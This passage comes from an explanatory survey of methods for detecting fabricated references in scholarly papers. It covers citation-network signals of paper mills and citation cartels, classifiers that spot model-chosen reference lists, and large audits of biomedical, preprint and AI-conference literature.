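An editor who lacks time to check every manuscript equally well can also use the prose to decide which ones to check more closely. Audits have found fabricated references more often in papers whose prose looks machine-written. The screener's search for leftover chatbot text can also help, since an author who didn't notice a chatbot's remarks in the text may not have checked the references either.

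Suppose, for illustration, that a journal has 100 manuscripts with 50 references each, and a detector flags 20 of the manuscripts. If 2% of the references in the flagged manuscripts are fabricated, and 0.25% in the others, then the flagged manuscripts contain 20 fabrications among 1,000 references, and the others contain 10 among 4,000. An editor who checks the flagged manuscripts first finds two-thirds of the fabrications after checking a fifth of the references.

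But 980 of the 1,000 references in the flagged manuscripts are real. Many authors use a chatbot to improve the English of a paper whose references they have collected and read themselves. The detector scores the whole manuscript, so its score can't help the editor tell the 980 real references from the 20 fabricated ones. If a search for one of these references fails, the editor has to judge it by the same evidence as a reference in any other manuscript.

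The remaining ten fabrications are in manuscripts that the detector passed. Some authors may have written every sentence themselves and then asked a chatbot for five recent references. A journal that checks only flagged manuscripts will miss all ten.

Checking manuscripts in order of priority can also be unfair if the checking stops partway through. Reference checkers wrongly flag some real works, so authors whose manuscripts are checked more often will face more unfounded queries. If the detector mistakes non-native English for machine text, those authors will mostly be non-native writers. The journal can avoid this by running the automatic existence check on every manuscript and using the prose only to decide which results a person examines first. Dominy describes a similar rule in investigations of paper mills, where one red flag is not a cause for concern but several together justify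 closer scrutiny.

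## Signals in citation and author networks

Some traces of paper mills and citation sellers appear only when an investigator compares who cites whom and who writes with whom across many papers. Suppose a database holds three papers. Ahmed and Bauer wrote paper A. Bauer and Costa wrote paper B, which cites A. Dahl alone wrote paper C, which cites both A and B.

In the citation network, each paper is a point and each citation is an arrow, so arrows run from B to A, from C to A and from C to B. In the co-author network, each person is a point, and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. Bauer has lines to Ahmed and Costa, and Dahl has none. Researchers can also group papers by journal and count the citations from one journal to another.

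### Journals that exchange too many citations

Some journals cite one another to raise their impact factors. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations that its papers from the previous two years receive in a given year. Journals in the same field cite one another anyway, so heavy citation between two journals isn't suspicious in itself. CIDRE, a program that Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2020) present in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, therefore compares the citations between two journals with the number expected from their size and field.

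CIDRE first sorts journals into blocks that roughly match research fields. It then calculates how many citations journal P should give journal Q:

expected citations = (citations P gives × citations Q receives × citations from P's block to Q's block) ÷ (all citations P's block gives × all citations Q's block receives)

Suppose journals P and Q are in the same block, P gives 500 citations and Q receives 200. The block gives 10,000 citations, 8,000 of them to journals inside it, and receives 10,000. The expected number of citations from P to Q is 500 × 200 × 8,000 ÷ (10,000 × 10,000), or 8. If P cites Q 90 times, chance can't explain the difference. CIDRE also requires that, of P's citations to Q's papers of any age, most go to papers from the last two years, which count towards the impact factor.

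Each journal then gets two scores. P's donor score is the share of its outgoing citations that go to other journals in the group through these excessive links, here 90 out of 500, or 18%. Q's recipient score is the share of its incoming citations that come from other journals in the group through these links, here 90 out of 200, or 45%. The program removes every journal with both scores below 15%, recalculates the scores, and repeats until no more journals drop out. It reports each remaining connected group that has more than 50 internal citations.

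Kojaku and colleagues ran CIDRE on 48,821 journals and found 184 groups from 2010 to 2019, averaging four journals each. As a test, they used 22 groups that Journal Citation Reports, which publishes impact factors, had suspended for excessive citation between journals. CIDRE found 12 of them, 10 before Journal Citation Reports did. Standard programs that only look for densely connected groups found none.

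CIDRE failed to detect some suspended groups because the data were incomplete. One group's citations came from two papers that the journal later retracted and the database did not include. When Kojaku and colleagues added the two papers back, CIDRE detected the group.

Some of the groups that CIDRE reports have innocent explanations. Two crystallography journals told authors to cite the paper describing a popular program if they used it, and that paper received 594 citations from the two journals in one year. The *Keats-Shelley Journal* publishes an annual bibliography, and citations from a single instalment accounted for more than half of the impact factors of seven literature journals. Kojaku and colleagues say that CIDRE should support expert judgement and not replace it.

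### The co-authors on a sold paper

People who buy places on the same paper usually don't know one another and are unlikely to write together again. Porter and McIntosh (2024), in *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises*, looked for this pattern with a measure called the clustering coefficient:

clustering coefficient = pairs of a researcher's co-authors who have written together ÷ all possible pairs of those co-authors

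If a researcher publishes ten papers in a year, each with four co-authors drawn from the same eight colleagues, nearly all of the 28 possible pairs of colleagues will have written together, and the researcher's clustering coefficient will be close to 1. If the papers instead have 40 different co-authors with no other links between them, each paper adds six pairs, so only 60 of the 780 possible pairs will have written together, and the coefficient will be about 0.08.

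A low coefficient alone is weak evidence, since a statistician who helps many teams would have one too. Porter and McIntosh therefore also required that researchers had first published less than ten years earlier, had more than 20 research articles in one calendar year, had a most frequent coauthor who was also fairly junior, and had a network of unusual size and shape. They ignored papers with more than 20 authors. They kept only researchers in the largest connected group, because regular customers of the same mills will sometimes be coauthors. This left 2,056 people for the years 2020 to 2022.

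Porter and McIntosh then compared these people with the researchers who wrote 3,739 articles that the Problematic Paper Screener had flagged for tortured phrases or for citing other problematic papers. They repeated the comparison with random sets of articles from the same years.

| Link to the 2,056 researchers | Flagged articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|
| One of them is an author | 10% | 1.2% |
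| An author has written with one of them | 37% | 16% |

The headline result is that 37% of flagged articles have this link, but so do 16% of random articles. Porter and McIntosh themselves consider the link too common for publishers to use in screening. The direct link is rarer but about eight times as frequent among flagged articles as among random ones, so it is much better evidence that the method detects something real.

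The method detects some kinds of paper mill better than others. The looser link covered 94% of the flagged articles with authors in Pakistan but only 25% of those with authors in China. Porter and McIntosh suggest that some mills sell individual authorship slots, while others sell a whole paper to one team, whose members may know one another well. The method can also implicate innocent people, because a lead author can sell slots on a genuine paper without telling the colleagues who did the work.

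### Newer searches for mills and citation sellers

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A paper mill detection model based on citation manipulation paradigm*, combined citations with the wording of titles. They built a network around articles linked to paper mills. Their program turns each paper's title into numbers and adjusts these using the papers and other records connected to that paper before classifying it. It was right 81.85% of the time on their own dataset.

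That is too low for automatic decisions. Porter and McIntosh quote an estimate that mills produce 2% of journal submissions. If the program made errors equally often on mill papers and genuine ones, a journal with 1,000 submissions would catch 16 of its 20 mill papers and wrongly flag about 178 genuine ones.

Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, started with suspicious accounts instead. A team member had found an article on Google Scholar that falsely named them as an author, alongside people who did not exist at the institutions given. This led the team to five accounts on ResearchGate, a site where researchers share papers. The accounts had uploaded 2,988 papers, many of which looked machine-written.

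Erdoğan and colleagues searched ResearchGate for papers with identical reference lists, a pattern also seen in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, and found 240 groups. Of one author's 436 citations on the site, 224 came from papers in these groups. Erdoğan and colleagues caution that being cited in these papers doesn't prove that somebody paid, since sellers may add other people's work as cover. Because of how the site loads its pages, they captured only about a quarter of the references, so some lists that look identical may differ in the references they missed.

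It is harder to tell a citation ring from a small field without known suspects. Spanakis, Alexandrou and Spinellis (2026), in *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals*, paired 9,431 authors who publish mainly in low-impact journals with equally productive authors in high-impact ones. The first group cited their co-authors 6.7 times as often, although the average rates were only 0.40% and 0.06%. Each pair shared one of only five broad subject areas, so part of the gap may come from small specialities in which most people have worked together. Spanakis and colleagues stress that their labels do not imply misconduct.

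The reason for a citation might help to separate the two cases. In *Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs*, Gupta, Udandarao and Bandi (2026) trained a program to sort citations by purpose, such as using a method or giving background. They combined the results with measures of how densely groups of computer science papers cite one another. The most suspicious group has 1,079 papers and 254 times as many internal citations as expected. Gupta and colleagues call 64.2% of the classified citations within this group superficial, which is not far above the 58% of all classified citations that meet the same definition.

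Network comparisons also need suitable controls. Šamárek and Martinek (2026), in *A Graph Approach to the Academic Publishing Network*, compared journals that two indexes had removed with journals still listed. Several network measures seemed to identify the removed journals, but when the researchers chose controls of similar size, only the breadth of subjects a journal covers remained a reliable signal. Given one removed journal and one control, this measure would identify the removed one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

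### Why an invented work drops out of the network

Suppose Dahl's paper C also cites paper X, which a chatbot invented. The database has no record of X, so the network omits the citation and shows C with two references instead of three. An investigator who studies only the network can't tell that a reference is missing.

Researchers often remove such references deliberately. Gupta and colleagues keep only citations between papers in their sample. In a case study of one university, Šamárek and Martinek kept a cited work only if the university's papers cited it at least twice, because works cited once enlarge the network but add little information about its structure. X would probably fail that test even if it had a record. These choices make sense for studying citation rings, whose members repeatedly cite the same real papers.

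Some indexes create an entry for an invented reference X, as Google Scholar does with its stub entries. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) warn in *GhostCite* that such references add "phantom nodes" to citation networks. X would have one incoming citation and no outgoing ones. But a real, obscure book could have the same pattern if nobody has indexed its references, so the pattern doesn't show that X is invented. If the index mistakes X for a real paper with a similar title, the network gains a link that looks normal.

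CIDRE and the ResearchGate study both work by finding who gains from unusual citations. With a fabricated reference, following the credit can lead an investigator to people who had nothing to do with it. *Testing Our Foundations* describes a reference with the title and venue of a real paper but the wrong authors, all of them prominent in computing education. They had not written any paper together that year and probably did not know that the reference named them.

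The co-author network is no more help when the authors of the citing paper are long-standing colleagues.

### Reference lists chosen by a model

In *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026) trained programs to distinguish reference lists generated by language models from those in published papers, with more than 93% accuracy.

The researchers started with 10,000 papers published in leading journals between 1999 and 2021, which had about 275,000 references in total. They gave GPT-4o, which could not search, each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked it for as many references as the paper had. They then looked for the suggested works in SciSciNet, a large publication database, by comparing titles and authors.

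The researchers kept only the references that matched a database record, and left out 779 papers for which GPT-4o had suggested no work they could match. This removed the fabricated references, along with any real works missing from the database, before the classifiers received any data. The "generated" lists therefore consist of existing works that GPT-4o chose.

For each remaining paper, they drew a small network of the paper and its references, linking each work to the others it cited. They removed references at random from the human list until it was as long as the generated one, so that a program couldn't tell the two apart by size. They also made random lists by shuffling real references among papers in the same field.

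The first classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. It used only the structure of the citation networks: how many links the works had, how close together they were, and how often two works linked to the same third work were also linked to each other. It distinguished human from random reference lists 89.6% of the time, but human from GPT-4o lists only 60.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The works GPT-4o chose cite one another about as much as the works in a human list do.

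The next classifier used embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. Mobini and colleagues added up the embeddings of the titles in each reference list. Finally, they combined text and structure in graph neural networks, which adjust each work's numbers using those of the works linked to it. They repeated the main tests with reference lists from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

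| What the classifier used | Human or GPT-4o | Human or Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure only, random forest | 60.8% | 53.9% |
| Structure only, best graph neural network | 57.7% | 50.4% |
| Title embeddings, random forest | 83.5% | 76.9% |
| Embeddings and structure, best graph neural network | 93.8% | 94.6% |

Most of the information the classifiers use comes from the titles. When Mobini and colleagues replaced the embeddings with random numbers, accuracy fell to chance. Graph neural networks trained on GPT-4o's lists were still 68% to 80% accurate on Claude's, so the two models' lists share some patterns. Earlier studies of models working from memory found that they tend to cite highly cited works, recent works and works with short titles. Mobini and colleagues do not determine which patterns their classifiers detect.

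The result indicates only that a program given a whole list of existing works can often tell whether a model chose them from memory. It doesn't show that the program can find a fabricated reference, or even tell which references in a mixed list came from a model. The test also used equal numbers of human and generated lists, and the models couldn't search the web, although many models now can.

A detector could compute an embedding from the words of an invented title alone, but this study didn't test whether that would help. Citation structure would help even less, because an invented work would be linked only to the paper that cites it, and so were some of the real works GPT-4o suggested. The titles of those isolated real works were nearly as close in meaning to the rest of the list as the other titles were.

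### Papers that share a non-existent reference

Investigators can build networks from the references that other methods discard. They would collect every reference without a match in any database, group those with nearly identical titles, and link the papers that cite them. Two papers by unconnected researchers would then be linked if both cited the same unmatched reference.

When two papers share a false reference, they often copied it from the same source. Xu and colleagues found the same slightly wrong title for AugMix, a method for training image classifiers, in 16 conference papers. They traced the error to the button that supplies ready-made references on OpenReview, a website that handles conference submissions. Linking papers by the Elsevier template reference would likewise have led to the conference templates. An investigator therefore has to rule out a garbled reference to a real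 work, and then a shared template or tool, before suspecting the authors.

Two papers are more suspicious if they share several non-existent references, especially if they have no acknowledged connection. One author may have copied the other's reference list, or the same person may have written both papers under different names. Looking for such overlaps applies the idea behind the ResearchGate study to works its network would normally leave out.

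Recurring invented authors can also link fabricated references. İlter found that the two names wrongly added to the CodeMixBench reference also appeared on another reference in the same paper, which had no matching record. Searching other papers' unmatched references for that pair might find more fabrications from the same source, even where the titles differ.

Investigators will probably find few links. Topaz and colleagues found that newly invented references rarely match those already in print, so a paper without any links could still be full of fabrications.

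### Authors and journals with repeated cases

Investigators can also link confirmed fabrications to the people who wrote the citing papers. One fabricated reference may be an accident, but an author with cases in several papers probably has a habit. The co-author network can help identify that author. If four affected papers have different lead authors but one person in common, that person may have prepared the reference lists, and the investigator can ask whether they did.

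Investigating authors can also save work. Porter and McIntosh found that about 1,700 researchers accounted for the thousands of suspect papers at the largest publishers, and recommended that publishers jointly investigate authors instead of examining each paper separately. The same reasoning applies to fabricated references if they are concentrated in a few papers, as in İlter's sample, where four of the 50 papers contained all 13 fabricated references.

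Authors who publish more will have more papers with fabricated references by chance alone. Suppose 1% of papers contain a fabricated reference, and these papers are spread at random. An author with 30 papers has about a 1 in 4,500 chance of four or more affected papers. Among 10,000 such authors, about two would reach four by chance, even though four would look damning for any one of them. An investigator who searches the whole database for repeat cases has to allow for this, and should read the papers before contacting anyone's employer.

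Journthe counts need a similar correction, because a journal that publishes 5,000 papers a year will have more cases than one that publishes 50, even if its editors are more careful. Following CIDRE's basic idea, investigators can calculate how many cases to expect from a journal's size and field, then look for journals well above that number. Šamárek and Martinek's experience with controls is a reason to compare journals of similar size. The comparison should also account for how well databases cover each field. Otherwise, journals that cite many books and theses will seem to have more fabrications than they do.

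### Real references that do not fit

Network methods are most useful when the cited work exists, because it then has a title, usually an abstract, and a position among other papers. A program can use these to estimate whether the reference belongs in the paper that cites it.

The simplest measure compares embeddings of the citing and cited papers. Vickers's often-misused article on animal communication, for example, should score poorly when cited in a paper about concrete. Other measures use the citation network. Erdoğan and colleagues describe a method that removes some citations at random and tries to predict them from the rest. A citation it repeatedly fails to predict doesn't fit the pattern around it. They also describe GLAD, a program that combines the network with the text around the citation. GLAD did better than simpler programs, but the test used simulated anomalies, which may be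 easier to find than real ones.

These measures will sometimes flag legitimate references. A biologist may cite a statistics paper for a formula, and a crystallographer has to cite the software they used. Original work that connects two distant fields will also look odd, because few earlier papers have made the connection.

A more serious limitation is that a relevant paper may not support the claim it is cited for. Mobini and colleagues found that GPT-4o's real references were close in meaning to the papers it was given. A chatbot asked for a source on a drug's side effects will probably choose an article about that drug, which will score well on relevance even if it reports no side effects. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* ranks this kind of fault as the hardest to detect. Relevance measures are therefore likely to catch more bought and padded citations than plausible mistakes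 by a model. For those mistakes, they can at best suggest which references a person should read first.

Network signals will become more useful as models invent fewer works, because a larger share of the faulty references will then pass an existence check. For example, if a checker suggests a replacement for an invented work and an author accepts it without reading it, a relevance measure may show that the replacement is about something else.

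## Audits of published papers

Two research teams have checked millions of papers for fabricated references and reached very different totals. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched biomedical papers for individual cases and found 4,046 over about three years. Yin and colleagues estimated that four large collections had 146,932 in 2025 alone, but did not identify the individual references. The teams searched different collections, but their rates differ by a large factor even for PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers that both used.

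### Checking references one at a time

In an interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz says the project began with a commentary that Topaz had asked a chatbot to polish. Topaz knew that chatbots invent references and checked the ones in the commentary, but a journal editor still found one that didn't exist.

Topaz and colleagues examined the open-access part of PubMed Central from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. As HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports, this gave them 2,471,758 papers with 125,615,773 references. They kept the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed ID and left out the other 23%. (Badalova and Mayr describe the condition as a DOI or a PubMed ID.)

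According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a program then fetched the record for each reference's identifier and scored how closely it resembled the reference. Poor matches went through several filters, including a language model that set aside references with only harmless differences, such as abbreviated titles. The program searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the titles that remained.

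Suppose a reference gives a title about bladder surgery and the PubMed ID of a real paper about asthma. The program retrieves the asthma paper and finds that the titles don't match. If no database has the bladder title, the audit counts the reference as fabricated. If the bladder paper exists under another ID, the audit records a reference error. A real title with invented authors doesn't count as fabricated, so the audit leaves out the most common fault that Topaz and colleagues found in their experiment with biomedical passages.

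Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the hardest problem. A false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly flag 9,710 of the 97.1 million references, more than twice the 4,046 fabrications the team reported. Human reviewers therefore checked the results. The team put the precision at 91%, which would mean that about 3,680 of the 4,046 were fabricated. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the team did not estimate how many fabrications it had missed.

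Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews, says in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that the validation covered 500 records but many details of the method are missing. Topaz stresses in ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026) that the method's core is a yes-or-no look-up in four databases, not an AI's judgement. That answers a worry about AI deciding what is fake, but outsiders still can't assess the filters.

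The rate rose steeply on both of the measures that Topaz and colleagues used:

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (fourth quarter only) |
| 1 January to 18 February 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

Tay distinguishes the share of papers with fabricated references from the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, though news reports often confuse the two. Between 2023 and early 2026, the share grew about tenfold. The number per 10,000 papers grew more, about fourteenfold, because the average affected paper went from about 1.1 fabricated references to 1.6.

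Of the 2,810 affected papers, 91% had one or two fabricated references and 246 had three or more. The worst example the team describes is a 2025 paper on a urinary surgery technique, in which 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. The fabricated references named real urologists, fitted the paper's narrow subject and were dated 2023 or 2024.

Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Topaz points out that reviews have longer reference lists, so the risk per reference may be no higher. Someone who relies on a review to sum up the evidence is still more likely to come across a fabricated reference than someone reading another type of paper.

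Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit. That leaves about 45 papers they had acted on.

### Counting the rise in unmatched references

Yin and colleagues measured the share of references that matched no record, and how much that share had grown since before ChatGPT. They did not try to decide which references were fabricated. Their data came from arXiv, bioRxiv (a preprint server for biology), SSRN (a repository for the social sciences, law and the humanities) and a random tenth of recent papers in PubMed Central.

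| Collection | Papers | References | Estimated share fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe their procedure in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They first dropped the 18.2% of references that had no title, then searched for the rest in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. They counted two titles as a match if they differed by no more than three single-character changes, if one began or ended with the other, or if they were nearly the same by a measure similar to edit distance. This matched 95.1% of the references.

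GPT-4o-mini then removed references to news articles, reports and other non-academic documents, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. It also re-extracted titles that software had misread, and a second search cut the share to 1.54%. Finally, the team looked up the remaining references in Google Scholar and accepted a work if the search returned a proper record of it, a stub entry with at least three citations, or at least three entries or papers containing the exact title.

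Some references still had no match, but that had been true before chatbots too. Obscure journals and formatting errors produce unmatched references every year. The team therefore subtracted the level of November 2022, the month in which OpenAI released ChatGPT:

share fabricated = unmatched share now − unmatched share in November 2022

Suppose that 30 of every 10,000 references had no match in November 2022 and 69 of every 10,000 have none in August 2025. The estimated share fabricated is 39 in 10,000, or 0.39%. The other 30 unmatched references count as ordinary errors. A randomly chosen unmatched reference from August 2025 then has a 39 in 69 chance of being fabricated, or 57%, but the calculation can't tell anyone which 39 they are. (The real calculation also adjusts for changes in which journals and conferences authors cite, since references to some are harder to match.)

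The subtraction works only if ordinary errors stay equally common. If authors had started to cite more works that databases index badly, the extra unmatched references would look like fabrications. To test this, the team had eight students search by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from the third quarter of 2025. In all four collections, the share that didn't exist matched the prediction within the margin of error. With samples of 100, that margin can be almost ten percentage points either way, so the check would not have detected a small change in the rate of ordinary errors.

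The method also subtracts any fabrications that already existed. Elsevier's template reference, for example, is part of the background level if it fails to match. The estimates therefore measure the growth in fabricated references since November 2022, not their total number.

The 146,932 figure is less certain than the monthly rates. Yin and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the monthly counts to project the last months of 2025. PubMed Central supplies almost two-thirds of the August total. A tenth of its papers could not contain that many fabrications at a rate of 0.27%, so the team must have scaled the sample up. For SSRN, 767 fabrications at a rate of 1.91% imply only about 40,000 references that month, compared with the collection's average of well over 350,000. The SSRN rate therefore seems to come from an unusually small batch of references and is probably the least certain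 of the four.

### Why suspicion falls on language models

In all four collections, the share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, began to rise in 2023, and climbed fastest from mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues used a different method and also found the sharpest increase beginning in mid-2024.

The two teams explain the delay between ChatGPT's release and the surge in fabricated references differently. Topaz and colleagues attribute it to the 100 to 200 days between a biomedical paper's submission and its publication. But arXiv and bioRxiv post preprints without that wait, and fabricated references surged there at the same time. Yin and colleagues suggest that the turning point came when chatbots gained web search and research assistants that compile references. This fits the preprint data better, though it seems to conflict with the experiments in which search reduced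 invented references. Their explanation and those results can both be right if search lowered the rate per reference but led many more authors to let a chatbot supply their references.

Yin and colleagues also tested whether fabricated references are more common where prose is more machine-like. They ran the detector Pangram on 127,182 arXiv abstracts and subtracted each subfield's pre-ChatGPT score. Subfields with more machine-like writing had more fabricated references, with a correlation of 0.441, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A second detection method gave 0.363. Individual papers with higher scores also had higher rates of fabricated references.

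A correlation of 0.441 means that differences in machine-like writing account for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Other causes, such as how well the databases cover each subfield, could also contribute. The detectors were also applied only to abstracts, and many authors use a chatbot just for polishing. The case is strong because the evidence from the timing, the subfields and the individual papers all supports the same conclusion. Paper mills alone would not obviously produce all three patterns unless they had also started using language models.

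Papers with fabricated references tended to have less experienced authors. Before 2023, the last authors on such arXiv papers had published 62.1% fewer papers than the last authors on comparable papers. The gap was 73.2% on SSRN and 27.4% in PubMed Central. By 2025 it had largely closed, because these authors had increased their output more than their peers. Papers with one or a few authors also had higher rates of fabricated references than papers by large teams, perhaps because fewer people checked the reference list.

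The people credited in fabricated references were often well known. Yin and colleagues tried to match the names cited in arXiv papers to real researchers working on related subjects. Names in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely to match anyone, but those that did match belonged to researchers with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than the researchers in comparable genuine references. This is probably because models are more likely to generate names that appear often in their training data.

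### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv has moderators who turn away unsuitable submissions, with help from automated screening. They don't normally check reference lists, but poor references may accompany other faults that they notice. Yin and colleagues had access to 30,981 submissions that arXiv rejected between January 2022 and August 2025. By the end of that period, an estimated 2.2% of the references in rejected submissions were fabricated, several times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, accepted papers are so much more numerous that 78.8% of the fabricated references got through.

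The team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. This estimate excludes manuscripts that journals rejected, because the team could follow only those that were published. Of 9,245 preprints with at least one unmatched reference, 3,992 had been published by December 2025. Reviewers may have stopped some of the others, because of their references or for other reasons.

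Publishing in a prestigious journal offers only limited protection against fabricated references. In PubMed Central, the tenth of journals with the highest impact had markedly lower rates than the rest, and the lowest tenth had markedly higher rates. Between them, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% without a clear trend.

After a paper is published, Google Scholar can create records for its fabricated references. Yin and colleagues counted references that Google Scholar listed only because other papers cited them, and that they could not trace to any real publication. The share of these citation-only entries, the stubs that worried Tay, has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. Some must be obscure real works, but such works were also listed before 2024, so they don't explain the rise.

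Citation-only entries can also make the audits less accurate. Under the team's rule of three appearances, an invented work counts as real if enough papers have copied it. The rule is sensible because a work that several papers cite usually exists, but it misses the most widely copied fabrications.

### Why the two rates for PubMed Central differ

Topaz found 4,046 fabrications among 97.1 million references, a rate of 0.0042%, or 1 in 24,000. Yin's rate for August 2025 is about 65 times as high, at 0.27%, or 1 in 370. Badalova and Mayr compare the two designs in detail but don't explain the difference, so the reasons have to be inferred from each team's methods.

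Part of the gap comes from the dates, because Topaz's overall rate is an average that includes 2023, when fabrications were rare. In the fourth quarter of 2025, the team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Papers in the audit had an average of about 39 references with a PubMed ID, so roughly 0.013% of references were fabricated. The difference in dates explains only a factor of three, and Yin's rate is still about 20 times as high.

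The excluded references could explain most of the remaining difference. At a fabrication rate of 0.27%, 10,000 papers with about 51 references each would contain some 1,370 fabrications, but Topaz and colleagues found 51. The same papers have about 115,000 references without a PubMed ID, and about 1.1% of these would have to be fabricated to account for all the missing fabrications. That rate is plausible, because an invented work has no PubMed ID of its own.

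Topaz and colleagues name the exclusion as a limitation, but it is an inference that most fabrications are among the excluded references. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article makes a similar argument, reasoning that few journals ask authors for PubMed IDs, so publishers or PubMed Central must have added most of them. Software that adds an ID by looking for a matching record will normally find none for an invented work, and the reference then drops out of the audit. It stays in only if the software attaches another paper's ID by mistake, or if the author or chatbot supplied one. Checking a random sample of the 28.5 million excluded references would show whether the commenter is right.

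Topaz and colleagues also applied a stricter rule than Yin and colleagues, who checked only whether a reference's title matched anything. Topaz and colleagues flagged a reference only if it conflicted with its identifier's record, survived the filters and was absent from four databases. Each extra condition removes some false alarms and probably some real fabrications. The number of fabrications missed is unknown because Topaz and colleagues did not measure their method's sensitivity.

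Errors in Yin's matching could also widen the gap. The team acknowledges that some unmatched references are real, and if the subtraction meant to account for them is too small, 0.27% is too high. The students' check of the PubMed Central references is consistent with a modest error, but not with an error of a factor of 20.

So the true rate in PubMed Central for 2025 is probably much closer to 0.27% than to 0.013%. Topaz's audit is more useful for correcting the literature, because it lists specific references in specific papers that an editor can check.

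### Audits of computer science conferences

Conference papers on artificial intelligence have been checked more closely. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) reports the detection company GPTZero's check of 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. The company's program flagged references that it could not verify on the web or in databases, and its staff confirmed 100 of them, in 53 papers, as probable fabrications. GPTZero sells the checking tool, so it has an interest in finding cases, but it published each reference with an explanation that anyone can examine.

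In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Samar Ansari sorted the 100 references by kind. Of these, 66 were entirely invented and 27 mixed real and false details. In four, the main fault was a working identifier that belonged to another paper. Two contained placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname", and one was little more than a plausible title. One of the mixed references lists nine power engineers who wrote a paper together in 2020, but gets its title, volume and pages wrong.

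Ansari stresses that all 100 references combined several kinds of deception, but this is partly because Ansari gave every reference both a main category and a second one. In 63 cases the second category was a plausible title, which almost any invented reference has. The 29 cases in which it was another paper's identifier are more informative. Counting the four above, a hurried reader who clicked on the identifier would find a real paper for a third of the references. Ansari also sorted the references alone, so nobody knows how far a second person would have agreed.

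*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of three language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP), including workshops. Software extracted 741,656 references. The researchers concentrated on those that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences, because good databases of such papers exist. They flagged a reference for a manual check when no title in the databases was at least 90% similar to the cited one.

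| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed fabrication | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5.5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14.4% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 40.7% |
| 4 | 28 | 17 | 60.7% |
| 5 to 8 | 39 | 32 | 82.1% |
| 9 or more | 10 | 10 | 100% |

A single flag usually means that the software misread something, but such mistakes seldom occur four times in one paper. An editor could therefore start with papers that have four or more flags. Checking only those would miss most of the 295 affected papers, since two-thirds of them had only one or two flags.

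The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. At EMNLP, the last of the three meetings that year, 3.7% of papers were affected, and most of those had gone through review for the main proceedings or its companion volume. Sakai and colleagues stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one fabrication, so they don't know the total number of fabricated references. They treat their count of affected papers as a minimum because they left out references to other journals and conferences.

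In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) ran their program RefChecker on accepted papers from NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and USENIX Security, a computer security conference. They counted references to works that don't exist and references with substantially wrong author lists, but not errors in the year or venue. In 2025, about one in 20 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two such references. They found such references even in award-winning papers.

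| Audit | Papers | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025 | 4,841 | 1.1% |
| Sakai and colleagues, language technology, 2024 | 7,236 | 0.28% |
| Sakai and colleagues, language technology, 2025 | 10,606 | 2.59% |
| Russinovich and colleagues, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | Accepted papers | About 5%, with two or more each |

For the same year of NeurIPS, Russinovich and colleagues report about five times as many affected papers as GPTZero, even though they count only papers with at least two such references. Their definition explains some of the gap because it includes real works with badly wrong author lists, an error language models often make. False alarms may explain more of it. GPTZero's staff confirmed each of their cases, whereas Russinovich and colleagues call theirs likely, and RefChecker wrongly flagged half of the real references in Badalova and Mayr's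 small test. However, Russinovich and colleagues followed up unresolved references with a web search, which should have removed many such errors.

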